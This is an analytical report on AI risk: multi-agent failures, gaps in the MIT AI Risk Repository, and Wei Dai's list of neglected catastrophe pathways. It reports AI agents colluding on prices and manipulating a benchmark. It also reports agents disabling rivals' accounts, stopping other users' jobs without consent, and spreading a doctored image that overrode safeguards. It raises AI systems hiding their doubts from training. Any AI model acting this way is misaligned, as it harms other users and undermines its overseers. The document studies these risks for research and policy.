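Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by whether the agents' goals are the same, partly shared or opposed, and by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It includes wars, lawsuits and any other outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for the rest, such as overfishing a shared lake. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but people want them to compete,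 as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

The pension-fund crash counts as conflict. The firms' clients would probably have lost less if all the agents had sold slowly, but each agent had a reason to sell before the others did.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. But more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because there the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found some early evidence of this when models that reason before answering became free-riders in games where players pay into a common fund.

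### Two cars and an ambulance

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to move left, as in India. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers checked them by hand.

In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words, and the two driving models each chose an action, such as changing lanes or keeping their speed. A run counted as a failure if their choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The driving models failed in 31 of 40 runs. Copies of GPT-3.5 without their special training failed in 2 of 40.

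The researchers call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous steering. They also chose rules that were bound to clash, so the 77.5 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often real systems will follow incompatible conventions.

### Ten agents and a shared service

Conflict can arise even when all the agents follow the same rule. Suppose ten people have AI assistants that use the same online service. An assistant can send the service a burst of requests, which gives its user 3 units of benefit but slows the service, so each of the ten users loses 1 unit.

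Sending a burst gains the assistant's user 3 and loses them 1, so it leaves them 2 better off whatever the other assistants do. If *k* others send bursts, the user ends up at 2 − *k* instead of −*k*. But if all ten assistants send one, each user gains 3, loses 10 and ends up at −7. They would all have been at zero if every assistant had held back.

In a test of one assistant, the user gains 2. A test of two also looks fine, because each user gains 3 and loses 2. With three assistants the users break even, and with four they start to lose money. Developers who test a few agents together can still miss a problem that appears when many agents meet.

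Several changes would fix this. The service could charge more than 2 for each burst. A single assistant acting for all ten users would hold back, because it would weigh a gain of 3 against a total loss of 10. Separate assistants would also hold back if they gave every other user's loss a quarter of the weight they give their own user's. The nine other losses would then count for 2.25, more than their own user's net gain of 2.

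*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which programs competing to download training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that they accidentally took some of the sites down.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures. The examples below all come from their report.

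| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide what they know, or can't convince others of it | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects | A fault in one agent spreads to those connected to it | In a network of up to a million agents, a single doctored image could spread instructions that overrode the agents' safeguards |
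| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour agents with harmful habits | GPT-4 agents that inherited successful strategies from earlier generations cooperated less over time |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another's reactions | Two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
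| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and making chemicals could together produce a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents, or use one agent to attack another | A capable model and a less restricted one produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts together, but in under 3 per cent alone |

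The factors overlap, and the list may not be complete. Emergent agency is the most speculative. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed goals or abilities of its own that posed an obvious risk.

### Larger groups and shared resources

Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier test called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

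Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked three small commercial models to write strategies for three games and then turn those strategies into code. In the first game, players could contribute to a common fund. In the second, they could prevent a disaster if enough of them contributed. In the third, they harvested a resource that grew back. The researchers asked for selfish strategies in some instructions and for strategies that served the group in others.

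The researchers then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and type of instruction that had earned other users more. Scores ranged from 0 per cent, the worst possible total for the players, to 100 per cent, the best. When the users played in groups of four, they eventually scored 65 per cent in the common-fund game, 57 per cent in the disaster game and 91 per cent in the harvesting game. In groups of 64, the scores were 4, 23 and 15 per cent.

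Group size probably matters because a group of four will sometimes consist entirely of cooperators. Such a group does well, so other users copy its members. A group of 64 is very unlikely to consist entirely of cooperators, and at that size selfish strategies took over in all three games.

The researchers asked for some of the selfishness, so these results are only partly about agents that are safe alone. The players also couldn't communicate or recognise one another, though many real agents can. But selfish instructions don't explain why 64 strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored only about 50 per cent in the harvesting game, because all of them were supposed to serve the group.

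### Teams that do too little

Agents can also waste a shared resource by leaving it unused. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. In one of the four settings, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models. The budget was too small for all their jobs, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most.

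Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone reached 64 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work, so a company that looked only at total output might choose the agents that treat other users worst.

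Some remedies were simple. Adding an agent to lead the team improved results at every team size, though Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead won't always be available when agents from different owners happen to meet. In another setting, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic and find new times for the patients they displaced. Giving every agent three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent achieved without those instructions. Developers can prevent some group failures by changing the individual agents, once they know what goes wrong.

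### High prices without an agreement

In the simplest textbook market, sellers offer identical goods and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller can gain by undercutting the others, so the price should fall to roughly what the goods cost to supply.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, repeatedly had language-model agents set prices in such a market. The result depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose one price each round were able to keep prices high. Other agents saw a summary of their own past profits and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices. When these agents competed with copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level.

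Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority inspecting a pricing agent needs to know what information the agent receives and how often it acts, as well as its model and prompt. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

There is also evidence from a real market, although it concerns older pricing algorithms, which petrol stations in Germany began to adopt widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.

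It is less clear whether language-model agents would keep prices high outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real companies differ in their models, prompts and information.

### Errors that spread

Small errors can add up as agents pass work to one another. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with more humour. After each rewrite, the model used the new version to answer ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. This score drops when a rewrite omits a fact as well as when it gets one wrong, so the experiment measures both lost and false information.

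Developers may be able to predict some of this damage. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors in the messages they received, and used the results to estimate how far errors would spread through a whole system. They tested this with three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with what happened (1 would mean a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Developers can therefore learn more from testing a single agent if the test includes faulty messages from other agents.

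### Agents already in use

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will interact much more as companies give them work in shared codebases and markets. In one experiment, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to translate a program, each into a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another, and the researchers watched them for four hours.

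According to the trade report *When AI Agents Clash*, AI agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began disabling one another's accounts. Such an agent was arguably never safe, but testing it alone would not have revealed this behavior because it would have had no rival to attack.

Much of the evidence comes from agents that may not have been safe alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that used one another's hacking methods during an attack, but agents willing to join an attack are not safe alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews studies in which groups behaved worse than their members, including one where organisations made up of agents met business goals better but did worse on ethics. It concludes that none of the studies had shown that the agents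 were perfectly aligned before they interacted. So far, the evidence that ordinary testing misses group failures is stronger than the evidence that perfectly aligned agents would produce them.

Many AI agents can meet without much happening, as they did on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from its first weeks and found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and that social behaviour largely failed to develop. But agents did cause security problems by leaking the keys that give access to online accounts.

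### Are these just ordinary problems?

A sceptic could say that multi-agent risk is a new name for old problems, which competition authorities and security teams should handle as usual. Economists have long studied overfishing and price-fixing, and security engineers are familiar with programs that spread from one computer to another.

Some of the experiments support this view. Bichler and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm with no language model kept prices near the maximum when it competed with itself. Putting someone in charge helped the teams sharing a budget, and that is an old idea too. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that their risk factors are "not specific to AI systems".

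They reply that AI agents differ from people and companies in ways that change both the problems and the remedies. Developers can copy an agent easily, and agents built on the same model may all have the same weakness. Agents can also act too quickly for people to intervene. Some arrangements work only because people have limited time. For example, few people would reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, but an AI assistant could do so in minutes. New remedies are also possible because agents are software, and could in theory read one another's code before agreeing to a deal.

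The sceptic is mostly right about the theory, but existing institutions may lack what they need to apply it. A competition authority that understands price-fixing may still be unable to see how a seller has set up its agents, and the outcome of the pricing experiment depended on that setup.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, set up as they will be in use, over many rounds of interaction. A hospital that owns all its agents could do this. Rival firms would find this harder because they may not want to reveal how their agents work. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests.

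Such tests also take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues report that teams of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models work with, to run 74 of their scenarios once. Their largest team had 52 agents, far fewer than might interact in a real market.

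## Which risks do published taxonomies leave out?

To show that taxonomies neglect a risk, researchers have to compare many of them using one set of categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 categories. The average document covers eight of the categories.

### How the researchers built the Repository

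In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic research, and seven preprint servers for work that combined terms for AI with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and "risk" or "harm". After following up citations and asking experts for suggestions, they had 17,288 records.

Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions which records to show next. They stopped when several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, which left 9,343 records unscreened. The software could rank relevant papers too low. The researchers already knew of four papers it should find, and it placed one of them several thousand places down the queue. A second model found that paper almost immediately.

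This work produced 43 documents that met the team's criteria, including nine that experts had suggested. Experts, authors and visitors to the project website later proposed another 122, of which 31 qualified. Recommendations therefore account for 40 of the 74 documents. Because every document added since the original search came from a recommendation, any recent framework that nobody recommended will be missing.

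To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one sector and country. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. After registering their plan, they also excluded documents about a single category of risk and documents that discussed sources of risk only in the abstract.

One researcher then copied out each document's categories and subcategories word for word, and one researcher classified each risk using the Repository's own two sets of categories. The first, adapted from Yampolskiy's grid, records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

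The second set sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It began as a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The Repository team tried it on a sample of 100 risks, looked for themes among those that did not fit, changed the categories and tried again. Many of the misfits concerned AI safety failures, security flaws and competitive races. The result has seven domains:

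1. unfair treatment of groups and exposure to toxic content
2. breaches of privacy and weak security
3. false information that AI spreads by accident
4. deliberate misuse
5. people's overreliance on AI and loss of autonomy
6. damage to the economy, society and the environment
7. problems with AI systems themselves, from unreliability to misalignment

The researchers divide these domains into 24 subdomains, which make gaps in coverage easier to find. In 2025 the average document covered about two thirds of the domains but only a third of the subdomains.

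### Common and rare risks

Any figure from the Repository should be cited with its version. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, released in August 2024, drew on 43 documents. The April 2025 version had 65 documents and 1,612 risks, and the December 2025 version added nine documents. Slattery and colleagues' paper uses the expanded collection. A later passage in the December announcement still describes the database as covering 65 frameworks.

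The table gives figures from the April 2025 version for 11 of the 24 subdomains. The document percentages exclude two documents that contained no risks the team could code.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 7% |
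| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Governance failure | 30% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Under 1% |

"Loss of consensus reality" refers to personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared understanding of the facts. "AI welfare" concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. In the 2026 paper, the share of documents covering AI welfare is still 3 per cent (two documents), while the share covering multi-agent risk has risen to 7 per cent (about five). One of the nine newest additions, a research agenda on language models by Usman Anwar and colleagues, includes safety failures among several agents.

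The documents' subjects are part of the explanation. Thirteen of the 74 deal with large language models and another 10 with generative AI, while 27 don't define the kind of AI they cover. Someone listing what a single chatbot can do wrong has little reason to consider what happens when several firms' trading agents interact.

In the 2025 version, 76 per cent of documents mentioned at least one socioeconomic or environmental harm, a higher share than for any other domain. But they listed social outcomes more often than their causes. Power centralisation and growing inequality each appeared in 41 per cent of documents, while competition between developers, which could help produce both, appeared in 21 per cent.

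The 2026 paper also lists far more risks that arise after deployment (62 per cent) than before it (13 per cent). The rest span both periods or have no specified timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development. The Hugging Face break-in, which began during a developer's internal tests, suggests that their concern is justified. However, nobody knows the correct proportion, because it depends on how often each kind of failure occurs and how much damage it does.

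### Five documents compared

Coverage varies widely between documents. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, covers few risks because it is about testing models for capabilities that could cause extreme harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers far more. The totals below are from the 2025 version.

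| Document | Subdomains, of 24 | What it covers or omits |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | 2 | Covers weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities |
| Critch and Russell | 4 | Covers weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of robustness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | 6 | Adds disinformation and surveillance, power centralisation and misalignment to the first three of Critch and Russell's |
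| Gabriel and colleagues | 16 | Covers all seven domains but omits unfair discrimination and competitive dynamics, among others |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 19 | Omits unequal performance, loss of consensus reality, devaluation of human effort and AI welfare |

The last row doesn't add up, since a document that omits four of the 24 subdomains must cover 20. The 2025 totals appear to leave out multi-agent risk. Hammond and colleagues' report is marked only for that subdomain, yet its total is zero. Counting multi-agent risk brings the total for Gipiškis and colleagues to 20, which is also the highest figure in the 2026 paper.

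People still quote an older maximum of 70 per cent coverage. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, announced that even the most thorough framework left out about 30 per cent of the risks in the first version of the database. That version had 23 subdomains, and the 16 covered by Gabriel and colleagues would be 70 per cent of them. The summary of the 2025 version repeated 70 per cent as the maximum, although its detailed table showed higher coverage for three other documents. The figure also refers to subdomains, and no document contains anything like 70 per cent of the individual risks in the database.

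The number of subdomains a scheme covers is a poor guide to its logic. Critch and Russell's decision tree is exhaustive, but it covers only four because the Repository counts the risks that authors name.

### What a count of mentions measures

A mark means that a document lists at least one risk of that kind, whether in a single line or a whole chapter. Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes and seven risk factors all fall under one subdomain, so one of the most detailed treatments of multi-agent risk has some of the narrowest coverage in the database. Their report is narrow on purpose, as is a long survey of AI alignment that covers only three subdomains, and a low total is a fault only in a document that claims to be comprehensive.

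Frequent mention isn't evidence that a risk is important. The Repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. Discrimination may appear often because researchers have documented many cases of it. Some of the repetition also comes from people who wrote more than one of the documents. Weidinger is the first author of three, two of which cover exactly the same 13 subdomains.

Counting individual risk entries instead of documents can reverse how two risks rank. Competitive dynamics appeared in four times as many documents as multi-agent risk in 2025, but multi-agent risk accounted for three times the share of entries. Long documents strongly affect the share of entries. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, more than a third of the total at the time. The share of documents is therefore the better guide to what a typical author leaves out, though it doesn't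 measure how thoroughly anyone has studied the subject.

The categories also separate the parts of a pathway. When a risk fits several subdomains, the researchers put it in the most relevant one. Suppose a taxonomy listed the pension-fund crash. The early launch belongs under competitive dynamics, the round of selling under multi-agent risk, and the agents' poor response to a sudden fall under lack of robustness. The Repository would give the crash one of these labels and would not record how the three parts were connected.

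A broad subdomain can also hide a gap. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which a third of documents mentioned in 2025, includes a person letting a chatbot make too many decisions. A document that mentions only that risk could count as covering the subdomain, even if it doesn't discuss whether humanity might permanently lose control of its institutions.

About 13 per cent of the risks in the 2026 version, 219 entries, have no subdomain because they gave too little detail or did not meet the team's definition of risk, not because they were new kinds of risk. One framework, for example, listed "governance - regulation" without explaining how regulation was a danger. Some vague entries may still refer to real risks, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", which the team set aside as too broad when coding causes. Slow, society-wide harms are hard to describe precisely, so a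 rule that requires detail could exclude them more often than harms such as privacy leaks.

Other researchers might also have made different choices. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would assign risks to the same categories, and they acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced errors. Keeping to a document's original wording can also mislead. If researchers write that "the model generates" a biased answer, the Repository may list the AI system as the cause even when they blame its designers.

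### Did anyone recode the older documents?

Multi-agent risk was a late addition to the Repository's categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, still describes the Repository's earlier scheme of 23 subdomains. By April 2025 the Repository had 24 subdomains and included Hammond and colleagues' report. If nobody then reread the older documents with the new subdomain in mind, the subdomain's low coverage would be partly due to its late addition.

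The marks suggest that this happened. In the 2025 version, only three documents were marked for multi-agent risk, and all three were among the nine that the team added that April. None of the 56 earlier documents had the mark, including Critch and Russell's tree, which has a branch for diffusion of responsibility. The team's published method describes coding new documents as they arrive and does not mention recoding the old ones.

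The researchers may instead have reread Critch and Russell and decided that competitive dynamics or governance failure was still the best place for that branch. Recoding might not change the broad result anyway. If five older documents should have been marked as covering multi-agent risk, coverage in 2025 would rise from 5 to 13 per cent, still lower than for any other subdomain except AI welfare. So multi-agent risk was probably rare in these documents, but the exact figure is unreliable, and the rise to 7 per cent by 2026 is weak evidence that authors are paying more attention to it.

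### Risks that cannot show up as gaps

The Repository can identify a risk as neglected only if at least one of its documents names it. AI welfare appears as a gap because two documents discuss it. Without those two, the table might have had no row for AI welfare, and the average document would have seemed slightly more complete.

The rules about which documents qualify make some omissions more likely. An essay about one overlooked mechanism might be the first to describe a new pathway, but the rules would exclude it both as a commentary and as a document about a single category of risk. The team evidently applied the single-category rule with some flexibility, since it admitted Hammond and colleagues' report. The 2024 version had no subdomain for multi-agent risk, so omitting that risk could not lower a document's coverage.

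## Which pathways appear on few lists, and why?

An informal list from 2019 includes several pathways that published taxonomies seldom mention. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, wrote it in a couple of hours because the sources of AI risk had become hard to keep in mind. Dai asked readers for missing items, aiming for a list complete enough that if nothing on it happened, people could say they had mostly eliminated existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell.

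The original list had 26 entries. The taxonomies also cover many of them, such as a race that leaves too little time for safety work, badly specified goals and a gradual loss of human influence. Others, such as "metaethical error", have no category of their own in the MIT Repository. Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI risk, offered to maintain the list and became its co-author in 2020. By August 2021 it had nine more entries, including tools that let many people build weapons of mass destruction and a concentration of power among the people who oversee AI.

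Dai numbered sources separately mostly to make them noticeable. Some entries are causes or special cases of others, so the list describes fewer than 35 separate dangers.

### Errors in philosophy

A metaethical error is a mistake about what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Dai also lists "metaphilosophical" errors, which are mistakes about how to reason through philosophical questions, and other philosophical errors in an AI's design, such as a bad rule for turning beliefs into decisions.

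Suppose a government asks an AI to plan the settlement of other planets, and the AI has wrongly concluded that digital minds can't suffer. It fills the planets with digital workers who suffer. The AI has followed its instructions competently, and nobody watching would see a malfunction. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai argues that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential value.

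Such errors are hard to catch because philosophy has no quick way to test an answer, whereas in mathematics a proof can settle a dispute. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output forever, so an observer can't tell that it has finished even when its answer is right. One reader suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and taking only actions that most of them rated acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

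Dai argues in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* that a philosophically competent AI should be unsure whether serving human values is right, because philosophers haven't settled what values are. Training that rewards firm loyalty might suppress this reasoning or teach the AI to hide its doubts. A reader proposed having one system do philosophical research without acting on its own behalf, while others simply follow instructions. This would avoid the conflict if developers could keep the systems separate, but the reader wasn't sure they could.

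Human values may be a poor target for AI alignment. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that makes them unreliable. Philosophers have debated these arguments for two decades, but Dale and Saad report that the alignment literature had not discussed them.

Others are more hopeful that AI will help. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy, even though people generally can't verify the answers. But somebody still has to act on those answers. Michael Dickens points out in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

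### Corrupted values

Dai lists accidental and deliberate corruption of human values separately. Both entries rely on a comparison between human moral judgement and an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. A classifier works well on pictures like those it learned from but can give absurd answers to unusual ones, and people's moral judgement may likewise be reliable only in fairly familiar situations. A helpful AI could put someone in a very unfamiliar situation by giving them sudden power or an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

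In the deliberate version, people use their AI systems to change other people's values to their own advantage. Dai thinks attackers have the easier job because they can measure success by whether the target starts to behave as they want. A defensive system has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to train one to do that. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would also prevent people from learning anything that might improve their values.

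One AI safety researcher thought the comparison was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they face something strange. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai suggested that cults and Nazism might be examples of people exploiting this. A more capable persuader could presumably exploit it more often.

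### Premature value lock-in

People have often abandoned bad values, which is one reason to hope they will correct their mistakes about AI. Value lock-in would prevent such correction by permanently building one generation's idea of what is good into powerful AI systems.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make lock-in technically feasible. AI could preserve a detailed statement of values perfectly, and institutions run by AI could pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. The argument shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is likely, since somebody would still have to build such institutions and give them enough power to resist everyone who wanted change.

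Lock-in can happen without a tyrant, as it would have if a parliament in 1750 had made slavery permanent by locking in its members' sincere beliefs. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar argument against aiming for a specific utopia, since today's best guesses may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

A podcast from Forethought describes a less obvious pathway. People might lock in something mediocre if they reject an AI's moral conclusions whenever they seem weird, but if they accept weird conclusions, they may fall for one of the persuasive wrong arguments that worry Dai. Keeping decisions reversible would limit the damage from either mistake.

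### Suffering inside the machine

"Mind crime" is the list's name for harm that an AI unintentionally does to minds inside its own computations. For example, an AI might predict how people would respond to a famine by simulating them in great detail. If the simulated people can have experiences, they would suffer even though nobody outside the computer was hurt, and the AI might run the simulation millions of times. Another entry covers people who control AI systems and cause suffering on a large scale before they are morally mature enough to recognise it.

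Few taxonomies mention AI welfare. *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, argues that solving the problem may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long sought without success.

Even if we knew that a system had experiences, we would still need to know whether they were good or bad. One participant in the discussion suggested that a life is bad overall only if whoever lives it would prefer to be dead or never to have been born. On this view, AI welfare is less worrying, because developers already train models to want to exist about as much as users want them to. Another participant answered that evolution could have given us a desire to live even if our lives contained more bad than good. Training might do the same to a model, so its apparent wish to keep running would be weak evidence about its welfare.

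### Threats and rash commitments

Suppose two AI systems with different owners have to divide 100 units of a resource, and each can irrevocably commit to a demand. If one commits to 80 first, the other does best to accept 20, because refusing would leave it with nothing. Each system therefore gains by committing early, and it can commit earliest by not stopping to think. If both commit to 80, their demands add up to 160 and neither can back down, so they either get nothing or fight.

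An entry added in February 2020 calls this the commitment races problem. It also covers the opposite mistake, in which a system waits too long and lets its rival commit first. Greater intelligence may not help much, because a rival can commit while the more careful system is still working out what to do.

Another entry is extortion between AIs. A blackmailer could pressure an AI that cares about the welfare of all minds with threats such as creating digital people who suffer. If the AI never gives in, and potential blackmailers know this, they have no reason to make the threat. But a blackmailer that has already bound itself to act might carry out the threat anyway, harming the people it creates.

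The list also includes mistakes in "acausal" reasoning, in which agents that never communicate act on predictions of what the others would do. Whether this is a sound way to make decisions is disputed. An AI that got this wrong might give in to a threat from an agent it had never met. So far, the case for all these pathways rests mainly on game theory and human precedents such as the Soviet Dead Hand system.

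### A society that can't reason together

In October 2020 the list gained an entry on persuasion tools and other narrow AI. It describes a scenario in which these badly damage people's collective ability to work out what is true, and humanity then stumbles into a disaster it might otherwise have avoided.

In a hypothetical scenario, every political party has a system that tailors its arguments to each voter. Neighbours hear different but convincing stories and stop trusting the sources they used to share. When a dangerous pathogen appears, the government can't persuade enough people that it is real. The disaster would fall under biological risk in most taxonomies. The loss of trust in shared sources would also make it harder to notice and correct the other errors on Dai's list.

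The claim is hard to test because the entry doesn't specify how far public reasoning would have to decline before a society could no longer recover. Dai suspects that defending people against AI persuasion may require a much better understanding of philosophical reasoning, and that this could take decades.

### What does a long list do to the total?

Dai's list is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several failures alone could cause catastrophe. A long list of unlikely failures can therefore add up to a substantial risk. If *n* independent sources each have probability *p* of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 35 sources at 1 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>35</sup>, or about 30 per cent.

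Dai gave no probabilities, and the 1 per cent is only an illustration. The total also depends on how the sources are related, even when each one stays at 1 per cent:

| Relationship between the 35 sources | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 35% |
| They are independent | 30% |
| All need an AI race, which has a 10% chance of happening and then gives each source a separate 10% chance | 10% |
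| One shared cause makes them all happen together | 1% |

The third row is probably closest to Dai's list, which begins with too little time for safety work and too little global coordination, both of which make later entries more likely. If a race were behind every source, preventing it would remove the whole 10 per cent, whereas solving one of the other problems would make almost no difference. Real sources are unlikely to depend so completely on one cause, so the true figure depends on how much they overlap, which nobody has measured. It also depends heavily on the chance assumed for each source. If the sources are independent, the total is about 3 per cent when each has a 0.1 per cent chance and 83 per cent when each has a 5 per cent chance.

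In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai concludes from disjunctive risk that a short pause in AI development may be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. Suppose there are five independent problems, each with a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if nobody solves it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 3 per cent. Solving the first problem raises it to about 6 per cent, but solving the last raises it from 50 to 100 per cent. A pause long enough to solve only one or two problems would barely help.

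This argument is much weaker if each problem is unlikely to be fatal. If there are 35 problems and each has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, solving the first raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points and solving the last raises it by 1 point, so each year of a pause would be worth about as much as the next.

### Why these pathways drop out

Researchers tend to choose problems on which they can show progress. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) calls this "streetlighting", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The post claims that most people working on AI safety pick easy problems over ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. It starts from this claim and does not try to convince people who disagree. Still, researchers can measure how often a model writes dangerous code, but they have no comparable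 measure of premature lock-in.

Several of these pathways also depend on philosophical views that many engineers don't share or have never considered. Dai cites a philosopher who thought such problems were important but saw "not much of an appetite" for them among AI researchers. Dai compares trying to build aligned AI without professional philosophers to trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Amanda Askell was the only professional philosopher Dai knew of at the companies attempting this at the time.

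Databases of AI incidents also rely on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it, and a simulated mind or a future generation can't complain to a newspaper or sue.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for preventing such harm. Dickens uses the term "post-alignment problems" for the existential problems that would remain even if developers solved alignment, including AI welfare and moral error. He says AI companies mostly ignore them, apart from a weak effort by Anthropic on a few. Companies have much less commercial reason to protect people who will live in a thousand years than to stop their models from insulting customers.

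### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai argues that neglect of this kind affects which safety work is worth doing. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to let an AI be released while the problem is unsolved. They may allow a release despite an "illegible" problem because they don't see or understand it. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai from June 2026, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed.

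Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it solves a legible problem, which will take six years. Researchers elsewhere need five years to solve an illegible one, so they finish before the release. If extra staff help the company solve the legible problem in four years, it releases the system a year before the illegible one is solved. The extra work has then made the outcome worse, even though everyone regarded it as safety research.

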